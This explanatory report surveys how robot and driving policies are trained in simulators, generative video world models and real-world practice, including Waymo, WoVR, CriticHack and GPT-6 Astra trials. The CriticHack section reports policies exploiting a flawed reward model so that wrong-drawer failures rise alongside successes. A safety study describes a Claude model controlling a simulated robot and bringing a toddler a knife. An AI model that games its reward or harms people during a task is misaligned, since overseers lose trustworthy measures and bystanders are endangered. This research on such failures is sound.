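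Crash statistics would leave out failures like these, because a car can drive through a closed work zone without hitting anything. Work zones also illustrate the breadth problem. Cones and temporary signs change a road that the car has on its map, and every site is a little different. Police officers who slow the traffic expect drivers to understand why. Simulators can include such scenes, as TerraZero does with construction zones, but someone has to think of them first, and the simulated version has to resemble what the car will encounter. The news reports don't establish whether Waymo's simulators, sensors, maps or driving policy were at fault.

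### How Waymo uses simulation

Waymo combines simulation with its road data. In December 2025, it described a cycle in which an automatic critic searches driverless trips for poor driving and proposes better actions, which become training examples. The company then tests the retrained system in simulation before putting it on the road. Sony similarly used Ace's matches to find where the simulator and the policy needed work.

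Recordings alone make a poor simulator, because they show only what the sensors saw from the route the car took. If a new policy turns earlier, the recorded images no longer match what the car would see. A generative world model can produce the missing views. In February 2026, Waymo announced one based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout or the weather and see how the driving system reacts. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant, which its cars would almost never meet on the road.

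Waymo has also published simpler tools, including Waymax, a simulator that represents traffic as moving boxes and served as one of Gigaflow's benchmarks. In Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, researchers get 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and have to generate the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The score measures how closely the result resembles real behaviour. Gigaflow's policy scored 0.62, while recorded human behaviour scored 0.72. Waymo evidently considers realistic behaviour important in a driving simulator, as well as realistic images.

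### What the road record can show about simulators

Waymo's record shows that a machine can drive among people more safely than the average person, over a very long distance, without a perfect simulator of roads or human behaviour. This matters because traffic is much less controlled than a table tennis court or a drone course. But the record doesn't show how much the simulators contributed. Waymo's cars also depend on several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, recordings of human driving, remote staff who can advise a car in unclear situations, and the company's choice of where to operate. Any of these could account for a large part of the safety advantage.

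Waymo could help separate them by publishing the crash rates that its simulators predicted for each new version of the software alongside the rates that followed on the road. It could also compare versions trained with and without simulated practice, testing the riskier one in simulation and on closed tracks. So far, Gigaflow shows that self-play in a crude simulator can produce a policy that drives well on benchmarks. Waymo's record shows that a system with many other parts can be safe on real streets, but no one has yet shown that a policy trained mainly by self-play would match it.

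Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and 17 years later Waymo's service still covers a limited set of mapped areas and has had to stop driving on freeways. Wang and colleagues describe the industry's expansion as gradual and city by city, largely because companies collect new human driving data in each place. If their Singapore result holds on real roads, a lane map and some simulated practice could replace much of that data collection.

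## Robots trained and tested inside generative video models

Physics engines are least reliable where objects touch, and most of a robot arm's work involves contact. A generative world model needs no equations for contact, because it learns from video to predict what a robot's cameras would record after a given series of motor commands. Researchers use such models to test finished policies and to train new ones by reinforcement learning, much as Dreamer 4 trained in its model of Minecraft.

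### How a video generator becomes a simulator

The starting point is a general video model that has already learned from a very large collection of clips. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, used Wan2.2, an openly available model with about five billion parameters. Let x₁ be a compressed version of the next few frames and x₀ random noise of the same size. Training mixes the two in a random proportion τ between 0 and 1,

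x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

and adjusts the network u to minimise

‖u(x_τ, τ, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

so that it learns which direction leads from the noise to the real frames. The context c contains whatever the prediction should depend on. WoVR's model then generates clips from pure noise as Dreamer 4's does, in five steps instead of four.

In an ordinary video generator, c includes a written description of the scene. Jiang and colleagues replaced the description with the robot's motor commands and trained the model further on recordings of the robot. Each prediction also depends on the first frame of the attempt and the four most recent frames. Given the next eight commands, the model generates the next eight frames. The policy uses the newest frame to choose more commands, and the cycle repeats. At ten frames a second, a 16-second attempt takes 20 rounds. From the second round on, the four most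 recent frames are all the model's own output.

The video contains no score, so a separate reward model has to provide one, as in Dreamer 4. WoVR uses a small image classifier that estimates whether the latest frame shows a completed task. Jiang and colleagues also tried a larger model that graded progress from 0 to 10. It sped up early learning, but the final results were similar and generating attempts took about three times as long.

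Reinforcement learning then compares several imagined attempts that begin from the same situation. An attempt with reward R gets the score

A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation

and training makes its actions more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores 1.62 and each failure −0.54. But if one of those successes happened only in the generated video, and the real cup would have slipped, training reinforces it just as strongly as the genuine one.

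Two earlier systems introduced most of these ideas. UniSim (2023) learned from robot recordings and other video, and policies trained entirely inside it could run on a real robot. Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) learned a small set of actions from internet videos of platform games, without any record of the players' button presses. Hou and colleagues describe how roboticists have since widened their use of such models, from checking or ranking possible actions to training whole policies and, most recently, to improving the policy and the model in turn.

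### Testing policies in Veo

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a video model only for testing. They adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. The model generates all four views together as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction. Some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. They ran each policy on the same combinations in the video model and on real robots, and people marked each eight-second generated clip as a success or a failure. The study included more than 1,600 real trials, counting those on altered scenes.

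The model ranked the eight policies accurately, although its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. To calculate the ranking error, the study finds the largest difference in real success rate between each policy and any policy that the model ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the model predicts 45%, 30% and 35%. It has swapped the last two, which really differ by 10 points, so the error is (0 + 10 + 10) / 3, about 7 points, even though every prediction is at least 15 points too low.

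Choromanski and colleagues also tested conditions that the policies hadn't trained on. They used an image generator to edit photographs of the scenes, ran the policies in the edited scenes, then rebuilt those scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that extra soft toys on the table would reduce the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The ranking error was 6 points, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. Comparisons between policies also worked well for new backgrounds and extra toys, but less well for unfamiliar objects, because every policy did badly with those.

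The clips also showed why policies failed. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the strongest policy reached for a familiar banana instead. The team could also look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one generated scene, a policy told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Both happened again when the team recreated the scenes with real props.

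The model still simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects, and sometimes an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Choromanski and colleagues consider generating consistent clips of a minute or more an unsolved problem. They also want to replace the human scorers with an automatic one and to generate the video more efficiently.

This is good evidence that a flawed video model can be used to choose between policies, which is one of the uses of a simulator. The conditions were favourable, though, since none of the eight policies had trained inside the model. The low predicted rates would also matter to anyone who wanted to know whether a robot was reliable enough to use, not just which version was best.

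### Training on imagined attempts

Jiang and colleagues went further and trained policies in their model. They began with a policy trained to imitate 25 to 75 human demonstrations of each task, had robots attempt each task another 120 to 210 times, and trained the world model on those attempts. The policy then trained only in the model before it was run on the real robots for 30 trials per task.

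On a Franka Panda, a precise research arm, average success on three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%. Picking up a banana and putting it on a plate improved most, from 36.7% to 86.7%. On an AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, the average rose only from 15.5% to 28.9%. WMPO, an earlier method that also practises in a video model, reached 64.5% on the Panda and 18.9% on the Piper. The gain on the Piper was larger, from 34.4% to 56.7%, when Jiang and colleagues started from π0.5, a stronger general-purpose robot policy.

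These are small amounts of real practice. The Franka's 360 attempts, which were used to train the world model, come to about an hour and a half of movement at the maximum length of 16 seconds each, not counting the time to put things back. The Piper's 570 attempts come to about three and a half hours. These figures leave out the general video and robot data used to pretrain the networks, which no one would have to collect again for a new task.

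A separate experiment tested what the world model added, using LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in which a physics engine stands in for the real world. Each method could use 2,500 attempts per group of tasks. Reinforcement learning directly on those attempts raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%. WoVR used the same number of attempts to train its world model, practised inside that model, and reached 69.5%. A learned simulator can therefore get more out of a fixed amount of experience, which is scarce for real robots.

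*Achieve What You Imagined* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) described a different source of reward. Its policy generates a video of the task being done together with the commands meant to do it, but the two often disagree. As the policy learned from demonstrations, the share of its videos that ended in success rose from 18% to 50%. When a separate world model predicted the results of the accompanying commands, only 6–13% of those results were successes.

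Qiao and colleagues turned this disagreement into a reward. The reward is higher when the predicted result of the commands looks more like the policy's own video, pixel by pixel, and when the last frame looks more like a picture of the finished task. Training changed only the part of the policy that produces commands, so it couldn't raise the reward by making the videos easier to match or the world model's predictions more favorable.

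They tested the method on a real UR5 arm with four tasks, using 490 demonstrations and no practice on the robot during reinforcement learning. Training in the model raised average success from 43.4% to 75.1%. Success at closing a laptop rose from 22% to 68%, and at stacking four cups from 33.3% to 83.3%. π0.5, adapted with the same demonstrations, averaged 61.4%. The reported counts imply about 230 trials of each policy, with 99 successes before the training and 163 after, so luck can't explain the improvement.

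Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, added a network that estimates how unreliable each imagined clip is. They compared generated clips with what the cameras had really recorded, scored the differences in appearance, depth and movement, and trained the network to predict the score from 0 to 1 without seeing the real recording. During practice, the reward becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

where H is the predicted unreliability and α sets the size of the penalty. On 50 clips that people had judged, the network gave a faithless clip a higher score than a faithful one 94% of the time. Image quality alone did worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is no sign that a prediction is right.

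The penalty only reduces the problem. Suppose that, among the eight attempts described earlier, the genuine success has H = 0.1 and the false one has H = 0.8. With α = 0.3, a typical setting in the experiments, the false success still scores 1.34, so training still reinforces it. With α = 1, it scores 0.20. But a larger penalty also discards useful attempts that look odd, and the best α differed between groups of tasks.

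On a real G1 robot, the success rate at putting a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand rose from 67.5% to 80.0%. That is five more successes in 40 trials, a difference chance could easily produce. A version of WoVR without the unreliability score reached 72.5%. In LIBERO, the score raised average success from 60.9% to 63.7%.

*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, by Wang, Chou and colleagues, presents the 3D World Simulator, which predicts a three-dimensional scene instead of flat video. It divides the workspace into small cubes, predicts how the contents of each will change, and fills the occupied cubes with coloured particles. A program can draw the result from any camera position, so the views are automatically consistent. The simulator runs at more than 50 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. Videos on the project's website show real robots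 folding cloth, inserting a plug and pushing a T-shaped block with policies trained only on data from the simulator. The website gives no success rates or amounts of data, so the videos show that transfer is possible but not how well it works.

The measured results on real robots are:

| Robot and method | Real data for these tasks | Trials per policy | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
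| Franka Panda, WoVR | 75 demonstrations, 360 attempts | 90 | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper, WoVR | 175 demonstrations, 570 attempts | 90 | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| UR5, reward from imagined video | 490 demonstrations | 230 | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| G1, HaWMPO | Not reported | 40 | 67.5% | 80.0% |

### Predicted successes that fail in reality

A world model for robots learns mostly from demonstrations, and most demonstrations succeed. If every recording of a gripper closing near a cup ends with the cup in the air, the model can fit the data perfectly by predicting a lifted cup whatever the commands are. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens.

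They adapted a world model trained on a large collection of Franka recordings to their own table, using successful demonstrations. Then they gave it 71 command sequences that had failed to make the real arm pick up and place a cup. In 65 cases, the predicted ending was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat. In a smaller test, 13 of 15 predictions counted as successes by this measure, while most of the human judges saw success in only eight. Even so, eight false successes in 15 would badly mislead a policy trained in the model.

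Their repair, CureWM, starts from a successful demonstration and changes the commands from some point on, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the cup early or tilting the wrist. The robot carries out the altered commands, and the model trains on both the attempts that fail and those that still succeed. The training data therefore includes cases where the same situation ends differently because the commands differ. Training on 90 failed and 55 successful attempts reduced false successes from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30 across two tests on new demonstrations. In the smaller test, the judges saw no false successes in the repaired model's predictions.

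Xu and colleagues ran larger tests in LIBERO on a model that also predicts a value between 0 and 1 for how well an attempt will go. They counted values above 0.5 as predictions of success. The last column gives the chance that a real success gets a higher value than a real failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell shows the result before and after the repair:

| Group of tasks | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | Success ranked above failure |
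|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 99% → 99% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

All the altered attempts came from the Goal tasks, and the repair helped most there. Three other models repaired the same way still predicted success for up to 43% of the Goal failures. The number of false successes is a poor measure by itself, as the LIBERO-10 row shows. The model almost never predicted success on those tasks, whether the attempt worked or not.

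The kind of failure in the training data also matters. In a matched comparison, training on 140 altered demonstrations separated the average values of successes and failures by 0.124, while training on 140 ordinary policy failures separated them by only 0.014. A team therefore can't fix a model just by adding whatever failures its robots produce.

Better predictions haven't yet led to better control. On LIBERO, the repaired model's own success rate was 96.6%, compared with 96.8% for a model trained equally long on the original data. In a simulated kitchen, one version of the repair cut successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. Xu and colleagues also found no clear benefit from using the repaired model to choose the best of several possible actions.

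Veo predicted too few successes, while these models predicted too many. Veo's errors were apparently similar enough across policies that they did not change the policies' ranking. A model that ignores the commands is worse for training, because the policy has to learn the difference between good and bad actions.

### Rewards for the wrong object

Even a perfect video would not help if the reward model misjudged it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem by training policies in the physics engine MuJoCo, where they could check what had really happened. The reward came from Robometer, a network that estimates from eight camera frames and an instruction whether the robot has succeeded.

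When instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, the policy initially succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Training with Robometer's reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points, so an engineer who watched only the success rate would have thought that Robometer was working, but wrong-drawer failures also rose by 10.9 points. With a reward based on the drawer's true position, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

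Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises reward but penalises moving away from the original policy π₀, the ideal result makes each attempt more or less common according to

π(attempt) ∝ π₀(attempt) · e^(r/β)

where r is its reward and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Suppose every attempt got the average for its kind, and β is 0.5. Successes then grow from 17% of attempts to 30%, wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, and other failures shrink from 69% to 47%. Robometer did rate successes slightly higher. But both outcomes scored far above the many attempts in which little happened, so both replaced those.

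The same problem appeared on a real Franka arm. In 120 trials of each kind of policy, training with Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% but also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. In a simulated stacking task, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

Based on this explanation, an engineer can predict the result of training from only a few hundred runs of the original policy. The engineer labels the attempts and checks whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. This prediction was correct in all nine cases that Luo and colleagues studied, and in seven of them they made it before training.

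They also found a fix. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started and redraws the pictures, and Robometer scores the new ones. A robot that opened the wrong drawer therefore appears to have done nothing. With this reward, success in simulation rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded 18.3% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time.

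The repair works because MuJoCo keeps a list of objects and their positions, while a video model has only images. Image editing might serve the same purpose, as it did in preparing scenes for Veo, but each edit could introduce new errors.

### Drift and unfamiliar objects

A video model that works from its own output gradually departs from what the cameras would have recorded. Jiang and colleagues measured this in LIBERO with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where 0 means identical:

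| Model | After 128 frames | After 512 frames |
|---|---|---|
| WoVR | 0.047 | 0.091 |
| OpenSora, as used in WMPO | 0.069 | 0.105 |
| EVAC | 0.106 | 0.146 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 0.164 | 0.315 |

For clips four times as long, the difference roughly doubled at worst. That is much slower than the exponential growth theory allows, but a small visual difference can still change whether a gripper is holding a cup. Keeping the first real frame available to the model helps. In a version of WoVR without it, objects drifted or disappeared, and the score after 512 frames was 0.133, compared with 0.091 for the full model (lower is better). Starting some imagined attempts just before the point where the policy usually fails gives the model less to predict, and this raised success on two groups of tasks from 79.7% to 82.5%.

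Drift also occurs because the policy, as it improves, makes movements that were rare in the model's training data. In LIBERO, success inside WoVR's model kept rising while success in the test environment fell behind. Collecting 1,000 new attempts with the improved policy and retraining the model closed the gap, and final success was 82.5%. Using 1,000 more attempts by the original policy instead gave only 77.5%. Jiang and colleagues skipped this update on the real robots to save effort, so its value there is unknown.

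Qiao and colleagues saw a related pattern on the laptop task. Success inside the world model peaked after 9 to 11 updates and then declined, while the reward kept rising. They suspect the policy had moved beyond what the world model could predict rather than become worse. Only trials on the robot could settle that, so a team using this method still needs some real tests to decide when to stop training.

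New objects are harder still. Xu and colleagues repaired a model using attempts with a cup, then adapted it to picking up a cube. Its scores for failed attempts improved only about a quarter as much as when they used attempts with the cube. Wang and colleagues warn visitors to their interactive demonstration that the cloth will look strange if they move the arms to positions outside the training data. Each of WoVR's real-world models covers three tasks on one robot. None of this work shows that a single model could prepare a policy for an unfamiliar kitchen.

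### Rebuilding real scenes in an engineered simulator

Some roboticists expect physics engines to win. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robot-learning researcher Kyle Vedder is highly confident that "the winning approach will be Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". In that approach, engineers rebuild a real scene in a conventional simulator, train the policy there and transfer it to the robot. Vedder compares robots with language models, which first imitated text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Robots are still at the imitation stage, and people can't correct them by hand on every new task.

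The comparison with language models is a good argument for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show which simulator to use. The experiments here give better reasons to prefer a physics engine. A physics engine tracks the position of every object, so it can check success directly and avoid Robometer's errors. Objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere. It can also run far faster. WoVR generates 23 frames a second, little more than twice the frame rate of the robot's recordings, whereas physics engines can simulate thousands of robots at once.

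Building each simulated scene has traditionally been laborious. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) describes a system for reducing this work, developed by SceniX, which World Labs acquired in July 2026. The system records a real task, including the robot, its sensors and the objects, and reconstructs it as an interactive simulation. It then produces thousands of variations in lighting, clutter, physics and camera position. World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations transfer directly to several kinds of robot and work for hours, and that simulated tests predict which policies will do better on hardware. An independent trial with published success rates would make these claims more persuasive.

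World Labs' system is only partly traditional, because it uses generative models to build its scenes. It also combines different techniques for each task, partly because cables, packaging and tools bend in ways that simple models can't capture. The case for learned simulators is strongest with such materials, since the physics engines in the *GAUGE* tests made large errors on satin and foam. Choromanski and colleagues add that making a conventional simulation look like the real scene can take months of expert work, while a video model handles many kinds of object in the same way.

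So far, the measured results don't show that learned models are better with soft materials. Folding a towel was one of WoVR's weakest tasks, with success rising from 10% to 20% with one starting policy and from 20% to 30% with the other. The fairest comparison would give both kinds of simulator the same robot, tasks, and budget of real data and engineering time, but none of these studies did that. For now, physics engines look better for measurable rigid objects and for any task where the reward must be exact. Learned models are more attractive when the scene is hard to describe but easy to film. A combination seems more likely to last than either alone, because a physics engine can track the objects while a learned model supplies their appearance and the forces that the equations get wrong.

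### Comparison with human performance

None of these studies tested its robots against people, but the results suggest that the robots would lose easily. After training in WoVR's model, the Franka still failed to put the banana on the plate in about one attempt in eight. The UR5 took an average of 41 seconds to close a laptop and nearly three minutes to stack four cups. These averages cover only successful attempts and include the time the robot spent waiting for its next commands. Most adults do either task in a few seconds and almost never fail.

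The choice of tasks partly explains this. Roboticists use video models for everyday object handling, which people already do almost perfectly, while the physical robots that beat champions did so in sports that reward speed. Current video models are also unsuited to such sports. WoVR's robot recordings have ten frames a second, and a fast table tennis ball can cross the whole table between two frames. Where the training method is known, every superhuman result on a physical robot has come from an engineered simulator, usually one corrected with real measurements.

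## Learning directly from real-world practice

A robot that practises on a real table needs no model of physics. It learns from real objects, so there is no sim-to-real gap and no simulator error to exploit. But the robot has only online access, which means it can't reset to a chosen state. AlphaGo never faced this restriction because it didn't have to act in the physical world. The robotics company Physical Intelligence points out that AlphaGo couldn't move its own pieces when it beat the world champion.

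### What an hour of practice costs

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) says that every hour of real-robot data "needs hardware, an operator, and a reset". Resets take the most work after failures, and a robot that is just starting to learn fails on most attempts. A cup the arm placed on a shelf is easy to put back, but a dropped one may have rolled under the table or broken.

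Practice also changes the robot. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) lists wear, sensor drift and maintenance among the reasons a trained policy gradually stops fitting the robot's body. Nguyen and colleagues found that most humanoids nevertheless keep a fixed policy once deployed, and that most robots discard much of the experience they gather. Updating a working robot carries risks, because training on a new skill can damage an old one. Nguyen and colleagues found no standard test for robots that are continually updated.

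Trial and error near people is dangerous. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put five of Anthropic's Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in everyday scenes. The models nearly always behaved well when they read the same situations as text. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate real-world rates, but they are a good reason to keep an inexperienced policy away from children.

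Real-world practice also can't run faster than real time, as a simulation can, so a physical robot arm needs a full day to gain a day's experience. Learning this way is therefore practical only if the robot needs far fewer attempts than AlphaZero did.

### Robots that learned by doing

DayDreamer (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was possible for simple skills. It used an earlier version of the Dreamer agent that later played Minecraft. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, with no simulator and no resets. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly. Two robot arms learned to pick up and place objects from camera images, approaching human performance. The robots trained mostly in a world model, which they learned entirely from their own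 experience.

HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) made practice more efficient by keeping a person beside the robot. The person first demonstrates the task a few times and supplies example images of success and failure. A classifier trained on those images gives the reward. The robot then practises, and the person takes over the controls whenever an attempt is going wrong. Both the robot's attempts and the corrections become training data, and the person intervenes less as the policy improves. On tasks such as fitting parts to a computer motherboard, the policies succeeded nearly every time after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded twice as often as policies trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

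In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a general-purpose policy, π\*0.6. Robots attempted long household and factory tasks while people corrected some of their mistakes. A second network learned to predict how far the robot was from success at each moment. Physical Intelligence then labelled each action by whether it had brought success closer than expected, and trained the policy to produce better actions when given the label for them. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. A robot using the policy made espresso drinks for more than half a day.

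These robots became faster and more reliable than policies that merely copied people, but neither HIL-SERL nor π\*0.6 was designed to test whether robots could beat a skilled person working by hand. Many of the demonstrations came from people steering a robot remotely, which is slower and clumsier than doing the task directly. A robot can therefore work much faster than its demonstrations and still be slower than a barista. Direct practice has made robots very reliable at single tasks, but none of these results is comparable to the drone's victories over world champions.

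### Who decides whether an attempt succeeded

A robot learns the wrong thing from practice if its attempts are scored wrongly, and people can't watch every attempt when there are many robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models can score the attempts. In the test, 22 models that process images and text graded 2,831 recorded robot attempts, each paired with its instruction, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). Their grades were compared with correct grades that people had checked.

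Because most robot recordings show successes, Lee and colleagues created extra failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the new instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. A model trained on this data, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.67 of a grade. The general-purpose GPT-5 averaged 0.81, but its error ranged from 0.28 on one collection of recordings to 1.37 on another. A smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 when it was trained without the artificial failures.

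Lee and colleagues then used the judges to train a real WidowX arm. The arm began with a policy that had learned many tasks by imitation, and practised two new ones for 6,000 steps each, which is at least 86 attempts. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
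| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the difference between the human judge and RoboReward could be luck on either task. The poor result with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, is less likely to be luck. With that model as the judge, the arm barely improved at moving the monkey, while the same amount of practice with a human judge brought its success rate to 75%.

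A judge's mistakes do the most harm early in training, when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose a judge recognises every success but also passes one failure in ten. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, 100 attempts produce 5 real successes and about 9.5 false ones, so about two thirds of the rewards go to failures. At a 90% success rate, 100 attempts produce 90 real successes and only 1 false success. This may be why human help is so valuable early on, and why automatic scoring is safer when training starts from a policy that already works fairly often.

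### Imitation and its ceiling

Such a starting policy usually comes from imitation. It can learn from recordings of people steering robots, which include the motor commands but are slow to collect. Ye and colleagues describe two sources that are easier to collect. People can record movements without a robot by using a handheld gripper that tracks its own motion, or they can wear cameras while they cook and clean. The camera footage shows skilled hands and real physics in ordinary homes, but someone has to reconstruct the actions and translate them to a robot with a different body.

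Training by imitation adjusts the policy π to maximise

Σ log π(a | o)

over all the recorded observations o and actions a. The ideal result chooses each action exactly as often as the demonstrators did. Suppose they took the cup by its handle 80% of the time and around its body 20% of the time. With the robot's gripper, the handle grasp works 70% of the time and the body grasp 95%. A perfect imitator then succeeds 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75% of the time, because nothing in the formula depends on whether the cup ends up in the air.

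Practice supplies the missing information. Suppose we let the imitator attempt the task many times, then retrain it only on the attempts that succeeded. After one round, it uses the body grasp 25% of the time and succeeds 76% of the time. After ten rounds, it uses the body grasp 84% of the time and succeeds 91% of the time. It now uses this gripper better than the average demonstrator, but its success rate can't exceed 95% until it tries a grasp that nobody showed it.

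A policy trained only by imitation can sometimes outperform the individual people it copies. If ten demonstrators each make occasional mistakes in different places, a policy that always takes the most common action avoids most of them. A machine may also carry out a copied movement more steadily than a person. But neither effect gives much reason to expect performance far above the best demonstrator. Practice took AlphaGo Zero past its human-trained counterpart.

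Errors can also make an imitator perform much worse than its demonstrators. If each of 50 decisions has a 1% chance of taking the arm somewhere that no recording covers, and the arm never recovers, it finishes only 61% of its attempts. Vedder adds that an imitator only observes, so nothing forces it to learn cause and effect. For instance, if the demonstrators always paused before gripping, the policy might learn to grip whenever the arm is still. Practice exposes such mistakes because the robot closes its gripper on empty air and gets no reward.

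### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can control robots on basic tasks it wasn't trained on. Vedder attributes this to Astra's pretraining, which he says included first-person video and recordings of people steering robots. If so, Astra had plenty of human behaviour to imitate even though it hadn't practised those tasks.

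Vedder's evidence is a test by Robocurve, a start-up that Y Combinator describes as building real-world tests for robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) links to the same test as an example of Astra picking up and placing blocks. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20.

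The larger tests showed the same contrast. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave Astra camera images and the robot's joint readings. Astra replied with how far to move and rotate the gripper and how far to open or close its fingers. An ordinary controller carried out the movement, and Astra received new images before choosing the next one. On real robots, it reliably completed simple pick-and-place tasks, but its overall success rate was 40%. It failed some tasks completely, and its mistakes included unsafe grasps and poor alignment.

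Newer models are improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes how the robotics company XDOF tested 16 tasks, 30 times each, on real two-armed robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares results from many robot benchmarks, including a set of very hard tasks on real robots.

| Test on real robots | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Block into a bowl | GPT-6 Astra | 95% |
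| Puzzle piece into its recess | GPT-6 Astra | 10% |
| Zhou and colleagues' tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 40% |
| XDOF's 16 two-armed tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 19.6% |
| XDOF's 16 two-armed tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% |
| Hardest tasks in Playground's comparison | Best language model | About 10% |

The XDOF results are the best measure of progress because the tasks stayed the same and the two tests were only two months apart. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

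Astra's success rates don't reflect how serious a problem its slowness is. Astra pauses for seconds between movements, according to Williams, and Playground found that each completed task in its hardest set took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computation. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team used Astra to guide a simulated walking robot. Thirty seconds of movement required 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or 2.8 hours in total. The simulator paused the physics during these calls, but a real robot would have fallen over while it waited.

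The Galbot Team also tested Astra together with π0.5. On ten difficult two-armed tasks in simulation, Astra alone succeeded in 26% of attempts. When π0.5 proposed the movements and Astra corrected them, the rate was 48%, with about 86% of the movement coming from π0.5. On simpler one-armed tasks, Astra did slightly better alone, succeeding in 49 of 50 attempts. Astra is evidently better at planning a task than at controlling contact, the skill that practice on a physical robot could most directly improve.

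*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) concludes that Astra can nearly saturate many separate benchmarks if it has good supporting software, examples and enough time. Transfer between tasks, recovery from failure, speed, cost and safety remain difficult. Astra is therefore almost the opposite of a racing drone, because it can attempt a very wide range of tasks but people do nearly all of them faster and more reliably.

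A model like Astra may also need less practice to learn each new task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test of this in simulation. Each model practises a task for five episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then tries the task in ten new scenes. This is close to measuring adaptation time, and a version on physical robots would be very useful.

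### A thousand robots

A fleet of robots can share what it learns, which could make up for slow practice. A thousand robots, each practising 20 hours a day, would collect 20,000 hours daily. Ye and colleagues combined six families of robot datasets, some of them simulated, and got about 10,200 hours. The fleet would pass that total on its first day. It would need about 490 days to collect 9.8 million hours, the time it would have taken to play the games from AlphaGo Zero's three-day run on a single physical board.

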